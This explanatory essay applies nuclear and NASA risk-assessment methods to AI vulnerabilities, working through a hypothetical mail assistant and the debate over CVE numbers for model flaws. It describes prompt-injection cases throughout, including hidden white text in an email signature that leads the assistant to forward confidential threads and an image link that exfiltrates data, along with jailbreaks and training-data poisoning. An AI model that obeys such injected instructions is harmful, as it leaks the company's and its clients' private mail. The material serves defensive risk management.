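# Risk-informed decisions about vulnerabilities in AI and cognitive systems: method and evidence

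## What a risk-informed decision is and what can be vulnerable in an AI system

To make a risk-informed decision about a system's weaknesses, the people responsible estimate what harm each weakness could cause and how likely that harm is, then weigh those estimates alongside other considerations. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. It suits AI systems because the teams that run them often know of more flaws than they can deal with.

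A hypothetical company has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, searches a shared folder for background, and drafts and sends replies. The company's security team knows of five flaws. Text hidden in an incoming message can make the assistant follow a stranger's instructions. The assistant can read every mailbox and send mail without anyone's approval. A persistent employee can get it to write things that its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone in the company can add documents to the shared folder, and the assistant uses them without checking where they came from. The component that opens attachments has a known bug, and a patch is available. The team can deal with two of the five flaws this month.

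### Risk as a list of scenarios

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the space agency NASA both work with a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. An analyst asks what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. For the mail assistant, with figures made up for the purpose, one month might look like this:

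| What can happen | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malformed attachment crashes the assistant for a day | 0.20 | $5,000 | 0.371 |
| An employee extracts an offensive text and publishes it | 0.10 | $10,000 | 0.171 |
| A planted document leads to a wrong promise to a customer | 0.05 | $20,000 | 0.071 |
| Hidden instructions make the assistant forward a confidential thread | 0.02 | $50,000 | 0.021 |
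| Hidden instructions make it send out the contents of every mailbox | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Every row has an expected loss of $1,000. Defining risk as probability times consequence therefore makes the five scenarios equal, although the company would barely notice the first and might not survive the last. Kaplan and Garrick considered that definition misleading for this reason. They defined risk as the whole curve produced by plotting the last column against the loss. (The column adds up the probabilities from the bottom, assuming that at most one of the five scenarios happens in the month.) The NRC, by contrast, held in its *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) that the triplets fully embrace the traditional definition. The two positions are compatible, since the products can be calculated from the triplets but not the other way around. A team that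 records only the products will therefore lack the information it needs to answer questions about the bottom row.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as when testers send the assistant a thousand booby-trapped messages and count how often it obeys. A probability is a degree of belief, which they calibrated with a lottery. Someone who gives a scenario a probability of 0.02 is as confident of it as of drawing one of 20 marked coupons from a basket of 1,000. Nobody has a frequency for whether a rival will try to steal this company's mail next month, so the team has to use a probability. Kaplan and Garrick argue that probability is meant for situations like this, where data are scarce. The 0.001 in the bottom row is still uncertain, and they add that an analyst needs a family of curves, not just one, to show how unsure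 they are.

No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of accidents at nuclear plants, objected that they worried more about the scenarios nobody had thought of than the ones on the list. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that this was a problem, but replied that it applies equally to any alternative to building reactors. They also suggested adding an "other" category with its own probability, and noted that there is always at least one piece of evidence about this category, because we know that no scenario in it has happened yet.

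The reply seems only partly right for AI, because the list of known failures is less complete for some options than for others. A company that goes back to having clerks read the mail has known for decades how that can fail, but people have had very little time to discover how an assistant deployed in the spring can fail. The assistant's "other" row should therefore be larger.

### Vulnerability, hazard, threat and exposure

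The five flaws are vulnerabilities, and none is a risk by itself. A vulnerability is a condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone or something violate an explicit or implicit security or safety policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adapts a definition from conventional software security and includes design decisions, configuration and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, along with coding errors. A hazard is a source of danger, such as the confidential mail within the assistant's reach. A threat is a person or thing that could turn the hazard into harm, such as a fraudster. Exposure is how much access the threat has to the vulnerability, and it is high for an assistant that reads mail from strangers.

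Kaplan and Garrick related risk to hazard with a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner. Adding safeguards reduces the risk, but never to zero. They also counted awareness as a safeguard, giving the example of a man who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox and would have said it was safe to reach in. Estimates of risk therefore depend on what the estimator knows, so a supplier that knows about a flaw and a customer that does not will estimate the risk of the same product differently.

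The second of the three questions is harder to answer for deliberate attacks, because attackers respond to politics, money and news of what works, whereas pumps fail at a fairly steady rate. NASA (2025), in the second version of its risk management handbook, advises analysts to treat any credible attack as certain to occur and to estimate the chance of harm given the attack. Suppose the booby-trapped message is certain to arrive, the assistant obeys one such message in ten, and a filter on outgoing mail misses one leak in five. The chance of a leak is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the figure in the fourth row of the table.

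This means the team doesn't have to guess about motives, but two flaws that are equally easy to exploit get the same figure even if criminals use one every day and nobody has ever tried the other. The 0.02 is also listed beside a 0.20 for crashes, which does include how often bad attachments arrive, so the analyst should mark which rows assume an attack.

The last two rows of the table each require two vulnerabilities at once, which a list of flaws would not show. The assistant has to obey a stranger and also have permission to send mail. Losses come from whole scenarios, so a team that ranks flaws one at a time can easily underrate a flaw that does damage only in combination with another.

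### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

The NRC defines a risk-based decision as one that rests only on the numerical results of a risk assessment. It does not endorse this approach, because it would rely on risk assessments more than their uncertainties allow, especially the uncertainty about completeness. A risk-informed decision combines the same results with other considerations, including safety margins, operating experience and defence in depth, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier. The NRC places this approach between the risk-based one and the older deterministic one, in which a regulator chooses a set of accidents and requires the plant to withstand them. A deterministic analysis explicitly covers what can go wrong and what the consequences would be, but leaves the likelihood implicit in the choice of accidents.

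NASA reaches a similar position by a different argument. *Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2010), a NASA handbook for its engineers, gives two reasons for keeping human judgement: the technical information has gaps, and decisions are a matter of values. If the gaps were the only reason, better analysis would one day justify deciding on the numbers alone, but no improvement in the estimates can settle a question of values. For the mail assistant, the argument from values looks stronger. Even with a perfect forecast of leaks, the company would still have to decide how much its clients' privacy is worth against a day of lost service.

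Leaving room for judgement also lets a manager use "other factors" to excuse a choice already made. The distinction is useful only if the estimate comes before the choice and the manager has to state what outweighed it.

According to the NRC, regulators had not systematically quantified the probabilities of reactor accidents before the 1975 study; most of their rules rested on experience, testing and expert judgement. In 1995 the Commission formally committed to wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that breaks accidents into chains of events and combines their probabilities, and the 1999 white paper defined the terms. At NASA, risk management had meant tracking problems during a project until December 2008, when the agency added risk-informed decision making to its requirements as a procedure for comparing alternatives before a programme commits to one.

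Software has too many known flaws for anyone to write a reactor-style study of each one. The public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known flaw in a product a unique identifier, started in 1999 with about 1,500 entries, and Spring and colleagues counted roughly 140,000 by August 2020. The software security field built quick triage tools instead. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

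### Systems that include people

A cognitive system perceives, interprets and decides. Here the term means software with learned components, alone or together with the people who use it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly allows that a system under assessment may include a human component. Including people affects which safeguards and vulnerabilities an assessment finds. For example, a clerk who must approve each reply before an AI assistant sends it is a safeguard, but becomes a vulnerability if they start approving every reply without checking it.

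Aydin (2025), an independent researcher, makes a broader case for this boundary in the preprint *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*. Security work traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Aydin proposes adding trust, meaning some check on the claims a system generates, and autonomy, meaning that people keep control of decisions the system contributes to. The evidence comes from a study of 151 people, in which some interventions made participants less susceptible to manipulation by AI, and from 12,180 trials on seven model architectures.

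The idea is useful, but the scores are less so. Aydin calls them risks but gives every kind of vulnerability the same impact, which leaves the third of Kaplan and Garrick's questions unanswered. The scale also assigns zero to the lowest-scoring kind, even though attacks of that kind had a median success rate of about 22% in these trials.

### The main kinds of AI vulnerability

An attacker can poison a model's training data by planting examples that make the finished model misbehave, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND distinguish 31 classes of vulnerability. They judge those in training data to carry the greatest overall risk, because the weakness persists into every deployment of the model. A company that rents its model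 can do little about this beyond asking its supplier where the data came from. It can do something about a similar attack, the planted document in the shared folder, because that bad data enters after training, through retrieval.

Other attacks work through the input a model receives in use. An adversarial example is an image, sound or text that someone has altered, often in ways a person would not notice, so that the model misreads it. Prompt injection is text placed in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The text may come from a stranger's web page or email that the model processes, so the attack can work without the user doing anything wrong. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that makes the model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. It is disputed whether every jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

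In an extraction attack, an attacker who sends enough well-chosen queries may recover passages of the training data, such as personal details, or collect enough answers to build a working imitation of the model.

Two further kinds of vulnerability lie in the system around the model. The first is excessive permissions, which let the model do more than its task requires, as with the assistant that can send from every mailbox. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, calls this excessive agency. The second is ordinary software bugs. Spring and colleagues mention buffer overflows, a classic memory error, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The existing system of catalogue numbers and patches handles such bugs well. The attachment bug in the mail assistant is of this kind, and it is the only one of the five flaws that a routine update will remove.

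### What is different about deciding

An exploit for a conventional bug usually works every time once an attacker has the right conditions, but the same malicious message may fail against a model 49 times and work on the fiftieth. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A developer who replays the attack 20 times after a repair that left the success rate unchanged has a 67% chance of seeing every attempt fail. Failed attempts are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than they would be for ordinary software, and the risk estimate has to include the number of attempts an attacker can make.

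Many of the flaws are also hard to repair completely. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the flaw in place. Unlike a bug confined to certain versions of one program, a weakness in a learning method affects everything built with it, and the firm that runs the product has no line of code to replace. Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that many AI vulnerabilities are only partly patchable and can persist from one model version to the next. They add that the same is true of some architectural weaknesses in traditional computing, so the difference is one of degree.

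Mitigations can also increase vulnerability. In Aydin's trials, the effect of identical defences ranged from a 96% reduction in vulnerability to a 135% increase, depending on the model. One preprint is weak support for such exact figures, but it is reason enough to test a defence on the model that will run it. The team then has to decide how much residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) it can accept, and who will sign off on it.

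Severity, finally, depends on what the system is connected to. The same injected sentence produces an odd reply in a chatbot that has no tools and a data breach in an assistant that can send mail. This holds to some extent for all software, but a language model is a general-purpose component, and one new permission can turn a nuisance into a serious flaw without any change to the model. Removing the assistant's right to send without approval would largely eliminate the last two rows of the table, and the million-dollar outcome with them, and would cut the expected monthly loss from $5,000 to about $3,000. This assumes that the clerk reads the drafts and that the hidden text cannot get data out by another route. That change, with the attachment patch as the second job, would be a defensible month's work. The injection flaw would stay on the list, because the assistant would be as susceptible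 to injected instructions as before.

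## Framing the decision: objectives, options and limits

The argument for requiring approval before the mail assistant sends a message started from a list of flaws. The change looked defensible, but nobody had yet written down what the company wants from the assistant, or compared the change with a better filter or with having no assistant at all.

NASA's procedure for this earlier work is Risk-Informed Decision Making (RIDM). *Achieving a Risk-informed Decision-making Environment at NASA* (Dezfuli, 2010) describes it as a way to decide on architecture and design, whether to make or buy a component, and where to spend budget reserves. NASA issued handbooks on the subject in 2010 and 2011. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the 2011 edition, sets out six steps. The team identifies objectives and a measure for each, lists the alternatives,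 analyses the risk of each alternative, writes up the results, deliberates, and selects an alternative and accepts its risk. In practice, teams repeat steps as they learn more.

A crewed mission gets a full analysis, but for NASA's least critical activities, Dezfuli and colleagues accept a few experts, simplified estimates and a memo. A company's decision about a mail assistant is closer to the second case, and a two-page write-up would probably be enough.

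### Objectives and measures

Stakeholders' expectations tend to be vague and conflicting. The company's clients want privacy, its staff want to spend less time on routine mail, and its sales manager wants quick replies. The team breaks these wishes down into a hierarchy until each objective at the bottom covers one concern and has an attached quantity, called a performance measure. Dezfuli and colleagues suggest testing whether an objective belongs in the hierarchy by asking the decision maker whether leaving it out could change the best choice. They warn that several objectives may each fail this test but still matter when taken together.

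For the mail assistant, four objectives cover the scenarios in the earlier table of losses as well as the reason for having an assistant:

| Objective | Measure | Estimate today |
|---|---|---|
| Keep confidential mail inside the company | Probability that a confidential thread reaches an outsider in a month, by any route | 0.021 |
| Put out nothing that the company would have to disown | Probability of a wrong promise or an offensive text in a month | 0.15 |
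| Keep the mail answered | Probability of losing a day's service in a month | 0.20 |
| Free staff from routine mail | Hours saved a week, less the time spent on approvals and corrections | 32 on average |

The list of objectives omits "reduce prompt injection" because it is a means to the first objective. Dezfuli and colleagues give the example of a launch vehicle whose objectives include "minimize slag formation", which presupposes a solid-fuel rocket. Counting successful injections would distort this decision in a similar way. Withdrawing the assistant would bring the count to zero, but the count would not include confidential threads that clerks send to the wrong address.

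The list of objectives also omits "minimise risk" because, in NASA's scheme, risk is the chance of falling short on each of the other objectives.

Dezfuli classed decisions that rely on a narrow set of modelled risk figures as risk-based rather than risk-informed. By that definition, a company that looked only at the first row of the table would be making a risk-based decision.

### Options

The first list of options should be broad, because a team can't choose an option it hasn't listed. The company could do nothing, tighten the filter on outgoing mail, remove the assistant's permission to send without approval, or limit the assistant to a single shared mailbox. It could also withdraw the feature and have clerks answer the mail again.

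The team then drops any option that breaks an imposed constraint, a limit that every option must respect. For example, if the company has promised its customers a reply within one working day and has no clerks to spare, withdrawing the assistant breaks that promise, but withdrawing it and hiring two clerks does not. The team also drops any option that is worse than another on every measure. Estimates at this point are rough, so Dezfuli and colleagues recommend keeping an option when in doubt.

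Doing nothing deserves the same analysis as the other options, because it has its own risks and is the baseline for judging what each change would gain. In the handbook's worked example of responding to a risk in a space project, Dezfuli and colleagues analyse a "No Action Alternative" alongside two remedies, one of them a different engine.

### What each option can promise

An option's future performance is uncertain, so analysts estimate a spread of outcomes for each measure. Comparing whole spreads is awkward, and comparing averages hides the chance of a bad result. NASA instead uses a performance commitment, which Dezfuli set at the level an option will miss with exactly the probability the decision maker is willing to accept. The 2024 handbook uses the term "risk-normalized performance target" for the same idea.

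Suppose the company's analysts produce ten equally likely forecasts of the hours saved each week under two options. If a clerk approves every message, the forecasts are 22, 24, 26, 27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 32 and 33 hours. If the assistant continues to send messages alone, they are 5, 12, 20, 30, 36, 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48 hours. The low figures are cases in which staff spend much of the week correcting replies already sent. The manager will accept a 20% chance of falling short, so two of the ten forecasts may be below the commitment. The company can therefore commit to 26 hours if a clerk approves messages, but only 20 if the assistant sends them alone, even though the average is higher without approval (32.3 hours against 28.2).

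Tolerances on separate measures compound. Dezfuli and colleagues set each target on the condition that the earlier ones are met, then multiply the probabilities. With four measures and a 10% tolerance for missing each target, the chance of meeting all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The chance of missing at least one is therefore about 34%, more than three times the 10% that a manager might mistake for the overall risk.

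A commitment also describes only one point on the spread of possible outcomes. At a tolerance of 20%, the commitment would be the same if the forecast of 5 hours had been zero. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore ask deliberators to look separately for options that risk exceptionally poor performance. For the mail assistant, that means considering the million-dollar leak on its own.

### Allowing for what nobody has listed

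The estimates so far include only scenarios that someone thought of. Dezfuli and colleagues report that experience suggests unknown or underappreciated risks may add as much as four times the known risk for a very complex mission with a very novel design. With that much added risk, an estimated 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew would become about 1 in 20, and the larger figure is the one to compare with the tolerance.

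Suppose the company sets a limit of 0.01 on the monthly probability of a leak and applies the factor of five to every option that keeps the assistant. It does not apply the factor to clerks working without the assistant, because the clerks' failures are familiar.

| Option | Leak in a month, known scenarios | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| Better filter, which misses one leak in 20 instead of one in five | 0.005 | 0.026 |
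| Clerk approves every message and misses one leak in 20 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Withdraw the assistant; clerks sometimes misaddress a reply | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The better filter meets the limit when only known scenarios are counted, but misses it once the allowance is included. That result depends heavily on a factor taken from spaceflight, and the right factor for a mail assistant might be two or twenty. But leaving the allowance out is equivalent to using a factor of one, which is the hardest value to defend for a product that has been in use since the spring.

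Analysis should stop once more precision could not change the choice. The clerk could miss nearly one leak in ten before approval exceeded the limit, so the company has little reason to pay for a careful study of how well clerks read. The choice does depend on whether the better filter should be assigned a factor of one or of five, so an afternoon spent trying to break the assistant in new ways would be more useful.

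### Deliberation and a documented choice

Dezfuli and colleagues want the group to include people with opposing views, because partisans are good at finding flaws in their rivals' ideas. When an option cannot meet a limit at the agreed tolerance, the group can drop the option, relax the tolerance, or ask whoever set the limit to change it.

The process lets the decision maker choose by any method, such as convening a panel, scoring the options or thinking alone, provided that they have the analysis and write down their reasons. They also need the agreement of NASA's technical authorities, who are engineers and safety and medical specialists whose funding does not come from the project. At the company, someone who doesn't report to the assistant's product manager could fill this role.

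The company's record might be short. The head of operations chooses approval by a clerk, which takes about four hours a week more, on average, than leaving the assistant alone. She rejects leaving it alone and the better filter because both exceed the limit on leaks, and she rejects withdrawing the assistant because that saves no time. She accepts a 0.5% chance of a leak each month. The record includes the sales manager's objection that replies would be slower. If a leak happens in March, a reader of the record can tell whether she accepted a known risk or overlooked something.

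### After the choice

NASA then applies a second process, Continuous Risk Management (CRM), to the chosen option. According to *Understanding Risk* (2024), a NASA staff webinar, RIDM sets the baseline performance requirements and CRM keeps possible shortfalls within tolerable limits. CRM is a cycle of five steps: identify, analyse, plan, track and control. It starts from the objectives, risk analysis, targets and their tolerances, list of known risks and selection report from RIDM.

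As Dezfuli and colleagues point out, the inherited analysis will probably cover only the measures on which the options differed. For example, a bad attachment can crash the assistant whether or not a clerk approves its messages, so a comparison of those two options could reasonably have left out crashes. The people running CRM then have to add them to the analysis.

Each scenario also needs its own limit, because staff deal with scenarios one at a time. The handbook's rule of thumb is to divide the limit for the whole objective by the number of significant scenarios, which in past experience has been about ten or fewer. If the limit on leaks is 0.01 and a leak can happen in four ways, each way gets a limit of 0.0025. Dezfuli and colleagues do not claim that the rule holds in general, and they still require a separate check on the total.

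In Dezfuli's 2010 account, a decision has to be reopened when no measure can reduce a new risk within the current requirements, or when an old risk becomes increasingly difficult to control. Suppose testers find that a hidden image link in a draft sends data out as soon as the clerk opens the draft to read it. Requiring the clerk's approval then can't prevent the leak, and if the company cannot block such links, it has to go back to its list of options.

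### Limits set in advance: Regulatory Guide 1.174

NASA's managers set tolerances for each decision. The NRC published limits that apply to every nuclear plant. They are in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998; the third revision is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide is for owners who want to change something in the design or operation that their licence covers, such as how long a safety pump may be out of service. It has five principles:

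1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the Commission's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

The numerical limits belong to the fourth principle, and the main ones apply to core damage frequency, the estimated rate of accidents in which a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged. An increase of less than one in a million per reactor per year is normally small enough to consider. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must also show that the plant's total is below one in 10,000. An increase above one in 100,000 is normally not considered. The limits for large early releases of radioactivity are ten times stricter.

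Small increases in risk can accumulate, so the NRC expects decision makers to track the total. It also says that an owner who bundles several changes should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events with a lower risk from rare ones. Both rules would suit AI assistants, which tend to gain permissions one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

A change that passes the numerical test can still fail on defence in depth or safety margins. The NRC includes these criteria because some failure mechanisms are unknown and so appear in neither the probabilistic assessment nor the traditional engineering analysis. A second barrier can help against a failure that nobody modelled. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have let owners remove every measure not needed for adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging even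 in a mature industry.

The two tests can give different results for the mail assistant. Once a clerk approves every message, a manager might propose saving money by switching off the outgoing filter. The assistant obeys one malicious message in ten and the clerk misses one leak in 20, so the chance that a confidential thread gets out is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, up from 0.001 with the filter on. For known scenarios, that is within the company's limit. But if the clerk stops reading and just clicks "approve", the chance rises to 0.1 without the filter, compared with 0.02 with it. The low estimate depended on the clerk's attention, and the filter limited the risk if that attention lapsed. Under one of the NRC's considerations for defence in depth, engineered systems are preferred, and an owner who relies on human action to make up for a weaker design has to show that the reliance is not excessive.

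A safety margin is the difference between the load people expect on a component and the load it can bear. If a clerk can properly read 300 drafts a day and the assistant writes 150, the company has a margin of 150 drafts a day. Doubling the assistant's workload would use up the whole margin, but an estimate that assumes the clerk misses one leak in 20 would not change.

### Errors at this stage

A team that evaluates only one option can show that the option lowers risk, but almost any safeguard does that. The error is easy to recognise because the team requests approval for a particular fix in a paper that does not list doing nothing as an option. A milder form of the error is to use risk analysis only to relax rules. The NRC expects owners to use the same methods to find requirements they should tighten.

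Another error is to choose a measure because it is easy to count. Dezfuli and colleagues discuss a project team that wants to maximise stakeholder support and tracks attendance at its status meetings. A stakeholder who sees the project as a threat may attend every meeting to monitor it. A mail filter's count of blocked messages has a similar weakness, because it rises when attacks increase and does not measure how many messages got through. Indirect measures are acceptable when someone has argued for their link to the objective. Core damage frequency, for example, stands in for the risk of death from cancer among people living near a plant, and the NRC derived its limits on that frequency from a stated goal for that risk.

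The third error is to set the limit after seeing the result. In the example of hours saved, a tolerance of 20% gives commitments of 26 hours with a clerk's approval and 20 hours when the assistant sends alone, so approval is the better option. At 30% the commitments are 27 and 30 hours, and sending alone is better. A manager who wanted that answer could get it by raising the tolerance ten points. NASA's procedure allows this, because deliberators settle their tolerances in the fifth step, with the analysis in front of them, and may adjust them as opinions mature. Dezfuli and colleagues do recommend testing whether the choice holds across a reasonable range of tolerances, and in this example it would not. A company can go further by having the manager write down a tolerance for each measure before the analysts report, and give a reason for any later change.

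## Recording AI vulnerabilities so that they can be compared

To compare vulnerabilities, a team has to record them in the same form, whoever found them. In the test used to compare options for the mail assistant, the assistant obeyed one malicious message in ten. If the only record of that test is a chat message saying that the assistant "falls for prompt injection", nobody can tell whether a new model version does better, or whether the flaw matters more than one that an outsider reported.

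### Where findings come from

Internal testing usually gives the most complete information, because the testers know the settings and can count their attempts. But they mostly find the weaknesses they set out to attack. For example, the prompt injection entry in CIRCL's copy of the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), a public list of weakness types, recommends testing with known attack techniques adjusted to the system.

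Outside reports come from customers, researchers and, increasingly, people running AI tools. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum in July on flaws found with AI, where some participants described receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates or false alarms, some cited files that did not exist, and good writing was no longer a sign of a sound finding. Speakers asked that reports include a proof of concept, tests, and only the detail needed to reproduce the problem. Most of the discussion concerned ordinary software, whose flaws are usually easier to reproduce than a model's.

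Incidents can reveal failures that nobody was testing for. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, dated May to November 2025. Misuse, which ranges from prompt injection to deepfakes, accounted for 81, and unreliable outputs for 36. Huwyler suspects that bias and drift (a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes) were rare in the sample because companies seldom disclose them. The company's own log of complaints and corrected replies may therefore be more informative about its assistant than any public database.

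A team can also find flaws by analysing the design without testing the system. Records of these flaws have no success rate at first, because nobody has tried to exploit them yet.

### What a usable record contains

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an email signature, and the assistant drafts a message that would send a confidential thread to an outside address. Here are two records of that flaw:

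| Field | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | None | MA-014, 12 September |
| Version and configuration | "The AI assistant" | Assistant 2.3 with the supplier's August model; reads all mailboxes; sends without approval |
| Policy violated | "Prompt injection" | Confidential threads stay inside the company |
| Conditions | "Malicious email" | Any outsider can send it; white text in the signature; the mailbox owner does nothing |
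| Success rate | "Works" | 20 of 200 attempts, using 20 wordings ten times each; 13 wordings worked at least once |
| Reach | "Critical" | Any thread in any mailbox, because of the permissions in MA-009 |
| Known mitigations | "Improve the prompt" | The outgoing filter stopped 16 of the 20 leaks; approval by a clerk not yet tested |

Everything in the poor record may be true, but nobody could repeat the test from it or set it beside another finding.

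The model version matters because a flaw may not persist in later versions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security and machine-learning experts, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warned that vulnerabilities can be short-lived when developers keep retraining a model, and can differ between locally adjusted copies. Attacks and mitigations may not carry over from one version to another.

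Musser and colleagues also described deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses can defeat facial recognition, for example, but most people who wear them are not attacking anything. The same difficulty arises with the mail assistant when a customer writes "please copy in my colleague", because the company wants the assistant to follow this instruction even though it comes from a stranger. Stating the policy makes clear what the tester counted as a success.

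A success rate means little without the number of trials. If attempts are independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 40% after one success in ten attempts, and from about 7% to 15% after 20 in 200 (95% intervals). The number of wordings matters too, because success can depend on the wording. Suppose the 200 attempts used 20 wordings ten times each, and two wordings worked every time while the others never did. The total would still be 20 in 200, but an attacker who knew those two wordings could expect to succeed almost every time.

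The reach field points to another record because this leak needs two flaws at once. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted CVE information to show more clearly how vulnerabilities combine. A cross-reference is enough to show this in a company's own list.

### Whether a model's flaws should get CVE numbers

A shared number lets a supplier, its customers and the makers of scanning software know they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish the records. The bug in the mail assistant's attachment component would normally have a number. People disagree about whether flaws in the model itself should have one.

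In 2020, Spring and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was a note from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The note warned that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, misclassify inputs at will. Spring and colleagues checked this flaw against the numbering rules clause by clause. Gradient descent has no vendor who could confirm the flaw, but the rules gave numbering authorities discretion. The rules also prescribed a single number for a flaw in a specification that nobody can implement securely. The flaw therefore seemed to qualify for a number under the letter of the rules.

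Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless preferred to call it a general weakness. Nobody owns the algorithm, and attackers cannot reach every model built with it. Many organisations also require their staff to fix numbered flaws promptly, and nobody knew how to fix this one.

The other case was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used object detectors. A CVE number for those models would allow specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras. But every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have open entries. Researchers might then become less willing to share their models. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred such entries a year, compared with 20,000 CVEs assigned in 2019. They did not recommend for or against assigning the numbers.

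NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the firmer position that a model should almost never receive a CVE number. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. It answers no to both in almost all cases, because anyone with unrestricted access to any model can attack it in the same known ways. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes it an attacker's commands. NVIDIA's one exception is a model deliberately backdoored through its training data, because people can track that specific compromised file.

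The strongest argument against CVE entries for machine-learning flaws is that they may not be useful. A notice that all language models can follow injected instructions gives an administrator nothing to install. The argument from precedent is weaker. NVIDIA says that CVE policy requires a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the rules that Spring and colleagues examined had no strict definition of a vulnerability and required acceptance of any flaw that a product's owner considered one. A CVE entry from 2019 covers a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models. A flaw shared by a whole class of products can also have a CVE number, as the one in the hash function MD5 does. The relevant difference seems to be that users of MD5 could switch to another function, while users of gradient descent had no secure alternative.

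Flaws without CVE numbers also tend to drop out of tracking. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security* advises companies to treat AI weaknesses as real exposures even if they have no CVE number. Zafran is a security vendor with an interest in the matter, but Spring and colleagues described how the gap arises. Scanners identify a software version and look up its CVEs. US federal agencies, when told to patch all known vulnerabilities, usually understood "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which required a CVE number. A CVE number alone would not close the gap, because a scanner that cannot detect which model a product contains cannot match the entry to that product.

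The CVE programme has had a working group on AI since August 2024. According to Zafran, the group's early conclusions are that prompt injections that only get past a filter generally do not qualify for a CVE number, but those that expose personal data or hidden functions can. In October, the CVE Board (2025) discussed the group's draft playbook, meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should get numbers. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view.

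Some prompt injections already have CVE numbers. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The summary gives the affected versions and the effect, but no success rate. CERT/CC can publish notes under its own numbers, including on flaws outside the CVE programme's scope. It published the gradient-descent flaw as VU#425163, without a CVE number. The criteria were still unsettled in July 2026, when Alhajjar and colleagues called for clear standards for cataloguing AI weaknesses.

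Under the working group's early position, the mail assistant's jailbreak would not get a CVE number. The hidden instructions might, because they expose mail. But the 2020 rules excluded products that are neither licensable nor publicly available, so an assistant the company built for its own use would not qualify. The open folder and the broad permissions are configuration problems, which CVE entries rarely cover. The company therefore needs its own numbers for at least three of its five flaws.

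### What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability

The company may still want to tell its supplier about the jailbreak and the injection flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market analysis firm. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% gave researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the others. A company should check for this protection before it tests a supplier's model.

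The policies accepted some kinds of flaw more often than others. Nine put unauthorised data access in scope and none excluded it. Ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. Only three accepted jailbreaks, while eight excluded them. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to mitigate fully. These counts are small and cover only published policies, which may differ from how vendors treat reports in practice.

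Some vendors exclude flaws that testers cannot reproduce consistently. They could easily reject an attack that works one time in ten, so a report to a vendor should state the success rate and suggest how many times to try the attack.

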